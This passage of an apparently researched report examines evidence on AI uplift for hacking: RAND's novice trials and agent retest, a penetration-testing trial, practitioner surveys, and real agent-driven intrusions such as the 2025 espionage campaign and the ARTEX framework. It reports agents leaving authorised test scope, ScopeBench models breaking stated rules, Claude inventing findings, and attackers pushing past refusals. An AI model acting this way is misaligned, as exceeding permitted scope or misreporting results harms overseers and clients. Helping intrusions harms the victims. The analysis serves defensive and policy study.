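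A statistically insignificant result can mean that AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. Suppose, for illustration, that RAND's participants had split evenly into four groups of about 40 (novices with and without AI, and technical participants with and without AI). If 12 of 40 novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 19 of 40 did with it, the gain would be 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 39. That range includes both no effect and a more than doubled completion rate.

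With completion rates like these, a trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points. That is more people than RAND had in total, including both novices and technical participants. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker, because in the same illustration the 13-point difference between their gains would have a margin of error of about ±30 points. AI may help novices more, as it has in some other fields, but this trial can't show that.

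The results on the harder chains are easier to interpret because nearly everyone with AI failed. The chatbots clearly did not enable most people to carry out those attacks, regardless of statistical significance.

Even that conclusion applies only to particular people, models and tasks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies, including some on cybersecurity. RAND's trial was not especially small by the standards of this field, since the median study they discussed had 110 participants. But the specialists described several problems that more participants would not solve:

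- **Stand-ins.** Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and may give up sooner.
- **Practice with AI.** Someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one at first and much more after six months.
- **Cheating.** Members of the control group can often get access to AI themselves, which makes the measured uplift too small.
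- **Narrow tasks.** A lack of uplift on one route of attack does not rule out uplift on others.

One of the specialists wanted studies to separate how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use the same model after several years of practice, two questions that people often confuse. RAND's trial addresses current use, but a decision about releasing a model also depends on how well people would use it after years of practice.

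### Comparing only the people who finished

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Although random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, the finishers may differ because AI can affect who finishes.

The illustration with 40 novices in each group shows how large the distortion can be. Say the 12 who finish without AI are the most able and take three hours on average. In the other group, AI cuts the time of 12 equally able people to an hour and a half, and it also enables 7 weaker people to finish in five and a half hours. The average for all 19 finishers is then about three hours. AI has halved the time of the able people and brought 7 others to the end, but a comparison of finishers shows no gain in speed.

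Comparing only the people who finished could also overstate how much AI helped. If frustrating answers from a chatbot made slower people give up, the remaining finishers would look faster even if AI had sped nobody up. But more novices finished the easiest chain with AI than without it, so an understatement seems more likely, and the true gain in speed may be larger than 2.2 times. A fairer comparison would include the people who didn't finish, for example by reporting what share of each group had finished after each hour.

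### What refusals did

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests for help with hacking. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests to get an answer. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient.

It is harder to tell whether refusals affected who finished. People who got further probably asked for more sensitive help and so met more refusals, which would make a simple comparison between those who met refusals and those who did not misleading. Randomly giving some participants a model with its safeguards switched off would test the effect directly. Without such a group, the trial measures the uplift from a model together with its safeguards. This is the relevant figure for someone using a commercial product, but it is probably too low for someone using a model that refuses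 less.

Refusals also change over time. A specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed about a cybersecurity study noticed that a model began refusing more often after an update. In a months-long trial like RAND's, participants who start later may therefore use a more restrictive product under the same name.

Hughes, a researcher at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, and two colleagues studied discussions on criminal forums and found encouraging signs that safeguards were helping to limit new forms of harm. But a low-skilled attacker whose records researchers recovered in 2026 met only nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex in more than 1,000 sessions, and most did not stop him for long, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Many of those sessions may have contained nothing a model would refuse, so the figures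 can't be compared directly with the share of RAND's participants who met refusals.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then tried the challenges again with Claude Code, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The results, which Sperisen and colleagues published in June 2026, were very different.

| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who attempted the challenges | 157 participants, half with AI | Claude Code, run by RAND's researchers |
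| How they used AI | As a chatbot | As an agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Less than an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved all of them |

Running the models on all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only occasionally, when a program stopped responding.

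Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025. They are more cautious about real systems, saying it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

### From advice to action

A person who attacks a system with a chatbot's advice still has to carry out the attack themselves. They describe the situation to the chatbot, run what it suggests, work out what the result means and report back. A novice can fail at any of these steps, for example by leaving out the line of an error message that explains the problem. Each exchange also takes time, and an attack may need hundreds of them.

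An agent runs scripts itself, so its user no longer has to understand each step, or even see it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the same change in ordinary programming, where people once had to copy a chatbot's scripts and run them by hand.

This could explain why the trial found uplift mainly at the start of each chain. A chatbot can describe an attack and suggest where to begin, but later steps depend on carrying out earlier ones correctly, which participants had to do themselves. An agent can help throughout the chain.

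However, RAND also used newer models in the retest. The version of Claude Opus was about six months newer, at a time when models were improving quickly. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

Other research suggests that the same model can do more when it has a reliable way to carry out its plans. The models that Anthropic tested on simulated networks had no special training in hacking, but they succeeded once Incalmo translated their plans into commands. The agent in RAND's retest was an ordinary coding product rather than a toolkit built for attacks.

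### Are novices really able to do this?

To succeed with an agent, a novice must get it running and keep it working on the task, and the agent must then complete the attack. RAND's retest measured only whether the agent could complete the attack. If an agent solves 95% of a set of challenges but only half of novices can use it properly, about 48% of novices will succeed.

The researchers who ran the agent had designed or studied the challenges, so they could easily tell whether a program had frozen or was just slow. A novice might wait for hours or give up. Installing the agent is another obstacle, though Sperisen and colleagues expect it to shrink quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain the steps. These problems are fairly small compared with learning to hack, but they make a test with real novices worth running.

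"Novice" can also mean different things. AISI uses the term "technical non-expert" for someone with some technical skill but little knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst. Such a person could probably install a coding agent without much trouble, but someone who has never typed a command might struggle.

In the retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using the progress that a different model had already made on a target. That run was easier than an attack on a fresh target, so the retest's times and costs may be somewhat too low. Outside the laboratory, a company that cleans up only part of an intrusion may also leave behind progress that the next attacker's agent can use.

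Nobody tried to detect the agent or shut it out, either, and a novice would be less prepared than an expert to respond if somebody did. Later results do not remove this doubt. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Zero Energy as AISI's most difficult range, but that range also had no human defenders, and AISI's own specialists ran the models that took it over.

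A model's test scores can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it, as a trial in biology shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether chatbots helped 153 novices with laboratory work related to making viruses. Models do well on written biology tests, but only 5.2% of the participants with AI completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The gap between the model's ability and the user's results should be smaller for hacking with agents, because an agent can carry out nearly every step of a computer attack, while a chatbot cannot handle laboratory equipment for a novice.

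### Evidence from people using AI

The NeuroGrid hacking competition offers some evidence about people who use agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight attempted at least one of the competition's 36 challenges over 72 hours. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but the ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5% of teams.

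This pattern fits the idea that AI helps weaker people most, but some of it comes from the cap on scores. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, so the ratio has less room to grow among strong teams. Teams also chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have differed in skill or effort. Even a low-ranked team in a hacking competition probably knows more than an untrained person. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the event, warns that beginners with AI can lack the knowledge to check its output and the skill to direct it.

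The low-skilled attacker with more than 1,000 recorded sessions broke into at least 14 companies without researchers to help him. According to researchers at OALABS, a malware analysis group, he often gave Claude short, vague instructions and let it identify weaknesses, write exploits and collect data. RAND's retest could not show whether a person with limited skill would succeed against real companies.

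He already had some experience of intrusion, though, since he ran the agents on a server he had broken into, using copies taken from other people. Short instructions are also weak evidence of low skill, because an expert might give them to save time. And one case can't show how often people like him fail.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a larger set of records. It reports that hackers of all skill levels now develop attacks with AI. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the research behind that story, found some people using AI to write very sophisticated malicious code. The records come from hackers who accidentally exposed them online, so they probably overrepresent careless people and underrepresent skilled ones.

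The forum study by Hughes and colleagues, however, found that criminals were not widely using AI to make up for missing skills. They searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for discussions of AI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program, while novices found little use for them compared with ready-made scripts.

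Timing is probably part of the explanation. The study appeared in March 2026, before RAND's retest, and most of the posts predate the models that RAND used. The study also measured people's behavior, which may lag behind the agent capabilities that RAND measured, because people can take a long time to adopt a new tool even when it works.

Sperisen and colleagues note that "script kiddies", attackers who rely on other people's code, used to need a skilled programmer to prepare exploits even for known vulnerabilities. An agent can now write these exploits on demand, which should help novices most where no working script exists or where the existing one must be adapted to a particular target.

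### What a novice still has to know

A successful crime takes more than breaking into a system, and choosing a target may be the easiest of the other tasks. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, describes how the criminals behind the 2016 break-in at Uber chose theirs. They had more than 100,000 working logins and ranked the organisations they could get into by the popularity of their websites. When they were arrested, they had used only one other set of logins. Sanabria concludes that there are more easy targets than attackers with time to exploit them. An untrained person can find a famous company as easily as an expert can, but may not be able to tell whether its data is worth stealing or how closely it watches its network.

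Avoiding detection takes more knowledge. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. A skilled attacker might notice these traces and change methods, but a novice may not know they exist. According to a University of Strathclyde summary of the forum study, hiding patterns from defenders was one of criminals' most successful uses of AI. However, Hughes and colleagues found the main effects in areas criminals had already automated heavily, such as running fake social media accounts, so this success may be weak evidence that a beginner could avoid detection inside a company's network.

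Agents can also create evidence against the people who use them. The owner of the compromised server found the records of the attacker who breached 14 companies. The records contained his instructions and the agents' actions. He had also given Claude a CV with his full name.

Making money from access seems difficult, judging by the same records. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth, and the attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to profit from it, but the logs contain no sign that he earned anything. Most of the policy blocks came at this stage. Hughes and colleagues describe the routine business of crime, such as turning stolen goods into cash and managing customers, as a major obstacle to expanding many criminal operations. Much of this work depends on contacts and trust. A novice can sell access to a more experienced criminal, but has to find one who will pay for it rather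 than take it.

In its report on the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic predicts that skill in building a scaffold around a model will come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers. Few novices could build one. RAND's retest shows that they don't need to build their own to attack simple targets, and ready-made agents keep improving, so this skill may remain an advantage only on harder networks, where experienced testers also have more to contribute.

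These remaining skills limit some attackers more than others. Earning a steady income from crime requires most of them, but someone who wants to damage a former employer already has a target and doesn't need a buyer.

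## What do experienced testers gain, and what work stays with them?

An agent mainly helps experienced testers do more in the same time, since they have the skills that novices lack. In the most detailed trial so far, testers with an agent found nearly three times as many weaknesses as testers without one, and far more of them reached the internal network. They still had to choose what to try next, restrain the agent and check its reports. Most also strayed outside the part of the network they had permission to test.

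### Forty testers on the same network

For this trial, Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience and paired those with similar backgrounds. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use an agent, and the other could not use any language model.

Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company network. An outer zone faced the internet, and three internal zones sat behind a firewall. The testers knew only one address and which parts of the network they were allowed to test. The agent was Claude Code, running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of an Anthropic model. Yu's team also ran the agent once without a tester.

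Experts checked every reported weakness and scored it from 1 point, for information of little consequence, to 8, for complete control of a target.

| | Testers with an agent | Testers without | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found, mean | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Weaknesses found, median | 14 | 2 | – |
| Score, mean | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Reached internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

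In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both more findings and a higher score. If the agent made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials. Testers with the agent found an average of 9.4 serious weaknesses, compared with 4.1 for the others. The testers earned roughly $150 each, and the model's fees were about 5% of their earnings.

However, the best score came from a tester without AI. The unassisted group also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with an agent found, and 11 of those were serious.

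### Many testers, one way in

Testers with an agent found weaknesses on an average of 5.7 targets, compared with 2.6 for those without one. Almost all of this difference comes from how many people got past the firewall. Those who did found weaknesses on about eight targets each, with or without an agent, and those who didn't found them on fewer than two. Only three testers without an agent got past it, so the comparison is rough, but the agent seems to have helped people get in more than it helped them search once inside.

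Twelve of the 13 assisted testers who got inside did so through the same web application. Two of the three unassisted testers got in through a network gateway, which none of the assisted testers managed to do. One assisted tester told the agent to try the gateway, and when that failed, the agent got in through the web application.

The assisted group might have done much worse without that one application, so the 13 successes are weaker evidence about other networks than they seem. People who use the same model may also overlook the same things, so a company could learn less from a second or third tester who relies on the same agent.

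### Can the agent manage without a tester?

Working alone, the agent found more weaknesses than the average assisted tester. But it kept investigating one website in the outer zone and never gained a foothold on an internal machine. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and agents can get further together than either can alone.

A single run is weak evidence for that. Seven of the 20 assisted testers didn't get inside either, so even if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of success, it would fail about a third of the time.

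Agents have done better alone in other tests. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the institute's research platform. An autonomous agent found a serious misconfiguration that took five steps to exploit, and a researcher who approved each of an agent's actions found the same one. One model found the attack for less than £150. The autonomous agent had an easier start than the one in Yu's trial because it began with an ordinary researcher's access and a clear goal, which was to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

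*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) finds that people can be the weak point when they work with AI. It studied 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, who could ask an AI assistant for help by chat during a 24-hour hacking competition with 17 new challenges. Over time, teams gave the assistant larger tasks, but often with poor instructions or too little background. The best of 12 autonomous agents, which wrote their own instructions and ran their own tools, would have placed second among the human teams, for $96 in model fees.

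These participants were less experienced than Yu's testers, and the competition left out much of the work that experienced testers do, such as picking a target on a large network or deciding whether a finding is real.

The choice of model probably matters too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in its family, although The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* gives its size as 552 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It scored 88.1 on CyberGym, higher than any rival in DeepSeek's comparison, but well behind Claude Opus 5 on a test of difficult academic questions. A model that is good at finding individual flaws but weaker at hard reasoning might well find 22 weaknesses and still miss the way in. The much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy range without help in all 12 runs, so a tester might add less to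 an agent that uses it.

### What the testers added

All 20 assisted testers began by giving the agent the whole job, along with its goals and limits. They then stepped in a total of 1,131 times. The median tester stepped in 44 times, or about once every 11 minutes, but one stepped in only 8 times and another 182 times.

Yu and colleagues classified these interventions by purpose, and some had more than one:

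| What the tester did | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Chose the next target, method or priority | 48% |
| Restricted or stopped the agent | 21% |
| Gave the agent information | 17% |
| Approved something the agent proposed | 17% |
| Corrected a mistake | 4% |

Testers put far more effort into directing the agent than correcting it. Just over half of their interventions came when the agent had paused for a reply, and in those cases they chose the next step about twice as often as they approved a proposal. When they restricted the agent, they usually did so unprompted, while it was still working.

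About two-thirds of the testers' interventions left the agent on the same line of attack, but some of the others changed the outcome. When one agent reported that it had run out of ideas, its tester told it to search more widely, and it went on to reach the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped there. A third tester moved the agent off a website where the agent working alone had stayed, and the redirected agent got in elsewhere. Testers also noticed when an attempt was taking suspiciously long. One agent, in turn, pointed out that its tester had misread some network information.

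Testers who intervened more often generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.70. Higher scores could also have led to more interventions, because a tester who has broken into several machines has more decisions to make. One tester scored 126 with 27 interventions, while another scored 135 with 83 interventions. The first used about three times as much computing. More computing may partly replace close direction, but two testers are too few to establish that.

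### More reports to check

More findings require more checking. The assisted group submitted 411 possible weaknesses and the unassisted group 139. Experts rejected 25.5% of the assisted group's reports and, based on the published totals, about 19% of the unassisted group's. The error rates are fairly close, but the experts had to reject about 105 reports from the assisted group and only 27 from the other.

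Some of the rejected reports repeated part of another finding, and others were wrong. One described a suspected flaw in a password-reset page as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account. Another named the wrong machine. Agents also left out real results they had found hours earlier, until the testers told them to look through their notes.

AISI had the same difficulty when it asked a coding agent to review its platform's source code. This method produced the most reports of serious problems, but many of the problems were minor or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so AISI found that this method took the most human time overall, although it was the easiest to set up.

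Pentest-Tools.com, a company that sells testing software, surveyed 158 security practitioners for *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026). Of the 147 who had used AI to generate findings, 88% said at least 5% of those findings needed significant manual checking. One respondent spent two days sorting 300 findings and discarded 250. Only 20% of all respondents said their team had a process for handling more than 500 AI-generated findings from one job.

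### Leaving the authorised scope

A penetration test is legal only within the scope the client has agreed to. In Yu's trial, 15 of the 20 testers with an agent went outside that scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without one. The assisted group made 505 out-of-scope attempts, and the other group made 8.

Four testers accounted for 87% of the 505 attempts, so the total exaggerates how badly a typical tester did. But when Yu and colleagues excluded those four and their partners, 11 of the remaining 16 assisted testers still went out of scope, compared with 2 of the 16 unassisted testers.

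Opportunity may explain part of the difference. Most unassisted testers never reached the internal network, where they would probably have come across other networks that were off limits. But opportunity can't explain all of it, because the agent working alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts without reaching the internal network.

Sometimes the agent ignored its instructions. One agent was checking two permitted networks when it discovered a third and tested that as well. In other cases, the tester and the agent both contributed to the mistake. One agent suggested several next steps, including testing a forbidden network, and the tester chose that network. The agent later recognised that the network was outside the original scope but continued because the tester had approved it.

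In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency without any tester involved. They gave eight models 30 tasks in which the only way to reach the goal was to break a stated rule, such as a ban on changing who owns a customer-support ticket. The models broke the rule in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

These rates are deliberately a worst case, since a real job usually offers a permitted way to make progress. They may also be somewhat high, because another AI model judged many of the runs and a human expert disagreed with 14 of the 50 violations it had flagged in a sample. But Yu's testers had permitted routes, and their agents still left the scope.

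More capable models did not always break the rules more often. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no rules, but it broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 66% for Sonnet. Writing the rules as a formal contract instead of a casual message made no consistent difference to how often models broke them, so Caldwell and colleagues advise testers not to rely on wording. Yu's team recommends software that blocks any action against a forbidden target.

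Constant supervision might also keep agents in scope. When Lin and colleagues tested agents on a university network, a researcher watched every run, ready to stop it, and no agent left the scope. Yu's testers also supervised their agents, but they were trying to break into a network at the same time, and one instruction could set off a long series of actions.

This problem hinders legitimate testers more than attackers, because a criminal has no authorised scope to respect. Some of the assisted group's gains in the trial are therefore ones that a professional could not accept without better controls.

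### How practitioners share the work

Yu's team also surveyed 167 people with testing experience, of whom 159 had used language models for testing in the past year. More than half of these users relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code, and only 9% on chatbots. The most common arrangement was to give the agent a goal and let it plan and carry out the steps.

Most of them (87%) said the agent still needed some human intervention, usually at important decisions, and 75% substantially checked its output before building on it. When asked to imagine a system that could do all the technical work itself, 85% of the full sample still wanted a person involved, most commonly to control risk and keep the work within safe limits.

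Users reported different problems depending on how much they delegated. The table shows the share of each group that named each problem as one of their most frequent. Each person could choose up to two problems.

| Problem | Help with single questions (18 people) | Separate subtasks (27) | Joint decisions (54) | Whole goals (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the target or where to attack | 56% | 33% | 43% | 28% |
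| Losing track of a complex environment | 39% | 59% | 46% | 25% |
| Attack code that does not work | 39% | 37% | 39% | 18% |
| Wrong technical judgements | 17% | 19% | 28% | 33% |
| Leaving the scope or safety limits | 6% | 26% | 17% | 43% |

People who delegated whole goals worried most about control, which fits what happened in the trial. Some technical problems had lower figures but were not necessarily rarer. Each person could make only two choices, so anyone who picked scope had one left for everything else. People may also delegate whole goals mainly on jobs that agents already handle well.

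The survey probably overstates how widely testers use agents, because people interested in AI were more likely to answer it. About 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, and over a third of respondents did not work in security.

Other surveys suggest more cautious use than Yu's, in which 82% of respondents used language models in more than a quarter of cases for work that follows a first break-in, such as lateral movement. Only 25% of the practitioners in *AI pentesting in 2026* used AI for this stage, although all of them already used AI tools. Most of those practitioners used it for scanning and writing reports, where mistakes are easier to catch. Fewer than a fifth were penetration testers, which may account for some of the gap.

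CREST, an industry body for security testing companies, surveyed 62 providers in 19 countries. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports that 69% used AI in penetration testing, mostly for drafting reports, summarising and analysing data. Many providers put the time they saved into deeper investigation or wider coverage.

### Do the best testers gain less?

Each group in Yu's trial included only three people with extensive experience, too few to show whether experts gain less from AI than other testers. Someone without AI set the record score, which suggests that experts might gain less, but this is only one result.

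In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They gave 24 experts and 24 novices two programs to analyse, one with help from a language model and one without. With the model's help, the novices' understanding improved by about 98% and matched the experts', while the experts hardly improved. The model's false suggestions about vulnerabilities sometimes misled them.

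But the participants worked in 2024 and 2025 with a tool that explained and labelled code, and they did the rest themselves. An expert gains little from an explanation they could have worked out alone. Yu's agent carried out attacks, which saves time even for someone who knows how to do them.

The NeuroGrid competition suggests that what experienced testers gain from AI depends on the measure. The top teams gained less than other teams in challenges solved, and the best human-only team beat the best assisted one, but the top teams gained more in speed. Help Net Security reports that assisted teams were slightly slower than human-only teams on average, but that the best assisted teams were several times faster than their human-only rivals. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports output gains of up to 4.1 times among elite teams and up to 1.4 times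 overall.

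## What have agents done in real intrusions?

Because experiments cannot show how attackers use agents in real intrusions, the evidence comes from AI companies, security companies and government agencies, which publish selected details of attacks they have seen. Since September 2025, agents have carried out most of the steps in some of these intrusions, usually by exploiting familiar weaknesses. It is much less clear how often the agents failed or how closely people directed them.

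### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts and notifying victims. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but named no victims.

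The operators chose the targets. Agents then scanned several of them at once, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested exploits. Once inside a network, the agents collected passwords, worked out which systems each password opened, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. They also kept written records so an operator could resume the work days later or pass it to someone else. Most of the tools they ran were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing.

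People made decisions at a few fixed points, where they approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take and keep. Anthropic reports how long the agent and the operator spent on two examples.

| Work | Agent's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness, then exploring the system behind it | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
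| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the operator's shorter working time goes with the shorter total time, and the longer with the longer, the operator was busy for 3% to 5% of the total. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise about 20 such jobs at once.

#### The 80–90% estimate

Based on the speed, number and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work independently and people did the rest. At its busiest, the campaign sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several operations per second, faster than anyone could type or read. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model was analysing stolen data rather than explaining things to a person.

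This is good evidence that software was driving the work, but weaker evidence for a particular percentage, because Anthropic does not explain what it counted. A share of actions can differ widely from a share of time, and the times in the table imply a human share smaller than 10–20%. Counting actions would also give a trivial scan the same weight as the decision to attack a particular government agency. The estimate covers tactical work, so it presumably leaves out the attackers' own work building the scaffold.

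Anthropic could also see only what passed through its own model. If the operators did other work by hand or with another company's model, Claude's true share of the work was lower.

#### False findings and outside criticism

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company gives no error rate, so Claude's errors can't be compared with the false reports in controlled tests.

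Most of the roughly 30 targets have no confirmed intrusion. False findings may have contributed, but so may good defences, and Anthropic cut the campaign short by banning the accounts.

Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the company's report for offering little that anyone could check. It contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses or code samples, that other companies could use to search their own records for the same attackers. Some researchers also doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic described.

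Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it recommends in the same document that defenders use AI. That is a reason for caution about the claim that the campaign was the first of its kind, but less of a reason to doubt that Anthropic's product produced false findings, since a company gains little by admitting this.

### Frameworks that anyone could download

The 2025 group had to build its own scaffold, but by the autumn of 2026 attackers could download one. The FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), describes an open-source agentic offensive framework that a developer released in July. The developer said it was for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

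The FBI reported that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in ten sectors, from banking and healthcare to defence. A user sets an objective in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents need little further instruction. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some of these installations may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes any behind firewalls.

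Users of the ARTEX framework include experienced groups. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (25 November 2026) names six that used it "to accelerate their existing workflows" when scanning, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. Microsoft's naming system classes two of the six as North Korean and at least two as Chinese.

The FBI also reports that most of the attacker-controlled copies analysts examined ran Chinese models, so Anthropic's records of banned accounts would not include them.

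#### The British and American warnings

Britain's NCSC issued its own warning on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post by three of its staff that reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC about incidents involving these frameworks. The agency named ARTEX as the framework receiving most attention and listed five others, but Martin gives no number of incidents.

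The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. These included passwords left in published code, unsafe default settings and services that required no login, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Some incidents caused downtime on public-facing services. In others, the attackers gained a foothold from which the agents could continue the attack.

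The agents also run tools that a typical attacker could already get. Even so, the NCSC describes the frameworks as "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. An attacker with these tools could always have tried every forgotten service on a network but never had the time, so an agent that can do it for them helps a great deal.

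The American agency CISA reached much the same conclusion on 30 November. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's view that the frameworks let attackers pursue more organisations, by more routes and at greater speed, but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

### What happened in under three hours

According to the FBI's November alert, some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (administrator-level permissions) in under three hours. An attacker with this access still needs to find and remove data or cause damage, so the three hours don't cover a complete attack.

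The FBI took the figure from someone else's published work, probably Microsoft's. Three weeks earlier, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) had described a campaign by a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that this group gained privileged access in under three hours "in multiple instances". The two warnings are therefore probably based on the same observations.

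Microsoft says the group had been breaching organisations since September, including some in government, aerospace, defence, finance and energy. The attackers breached ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and used that breach to try to reach its customers. Most of the group's attempts failed, but it gained lasting privileged access to cloud systems at many organisations. The three-hour figure describes some of the fastest successes, and Microsoft's account, as Greig reports it, doesn't include a typical time.

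#### 2,250 organisations tried

The attackers reached more than 2,250 tenants at a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, according to Microsoft's figures in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a cloud service. The FBI's alert of 13 November says the compromise "enabled access to" those tenants, but the text of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), posted six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins. That wording fits Microsoft's figures better, so 2,250 is probably the number of organisations the attackers tried to enter, and they must have entered fewer.

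The rate of attempts is also weak evidence of AI use. An ordinary script could sustain 2,900 attempts a minute across 2,250 tenants indefinitely, since that is only slightly more than one attempt per tenant per minute. The three-hour intrusions are better evidence of an agent, because someone or something had to interpret each result and choose the next step.

It is uncertain how much of that a person did. The security company Huntress examined its own data from the attack. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress describes scripted tools "steered by an operator" and considers this consistent with Microsoft's view that an AI agent drove the attack. Both descriptions could be accurate if a person set the direction while an agent chose and ran the individual steps, much as in the 2025 campaign.

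Microsoft was well placed to see the sign-ins and their timing because the attackers were abusing accounts in its own cloud service. The link between the attackers and the Chinese government is a judgement.

### Banks in South Korea and Japan

Criminals used the same framework. The FBI describes financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which the attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. It does not say how long the intrusions took or which decisions the attackers made themselves.

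There is less detail about the attacks in Japan. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that ARTEX was implicated in multiple attacks on Japanese and South Korean financial institutions, and that the attacks caused national scandals in both countries. Greig does not name the Japanese victims or say when the attacks happened, how fast they were or how much people controlled them. The FBI lists the South Korean attacks among its notable campaigns but omits the Japanese ones. Because "implicated" also falls short of a confirmed finding, the Japanese cases add little to what is known about agents' abilities.

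Amazon published its own findings on the same day as the FBI. Greig reports that Amazon saw several groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then using those keys to run agents that searched for more. A separate campaign used live deepfake video to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, concluded that such frameworks had moved from experiments to sustained operations with "minimal human intervention". A scheme that pays for its own computing can run for a long time without supervision, which supports his conclusion. But Greig does not report how often people stepped in.

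### The server Google found

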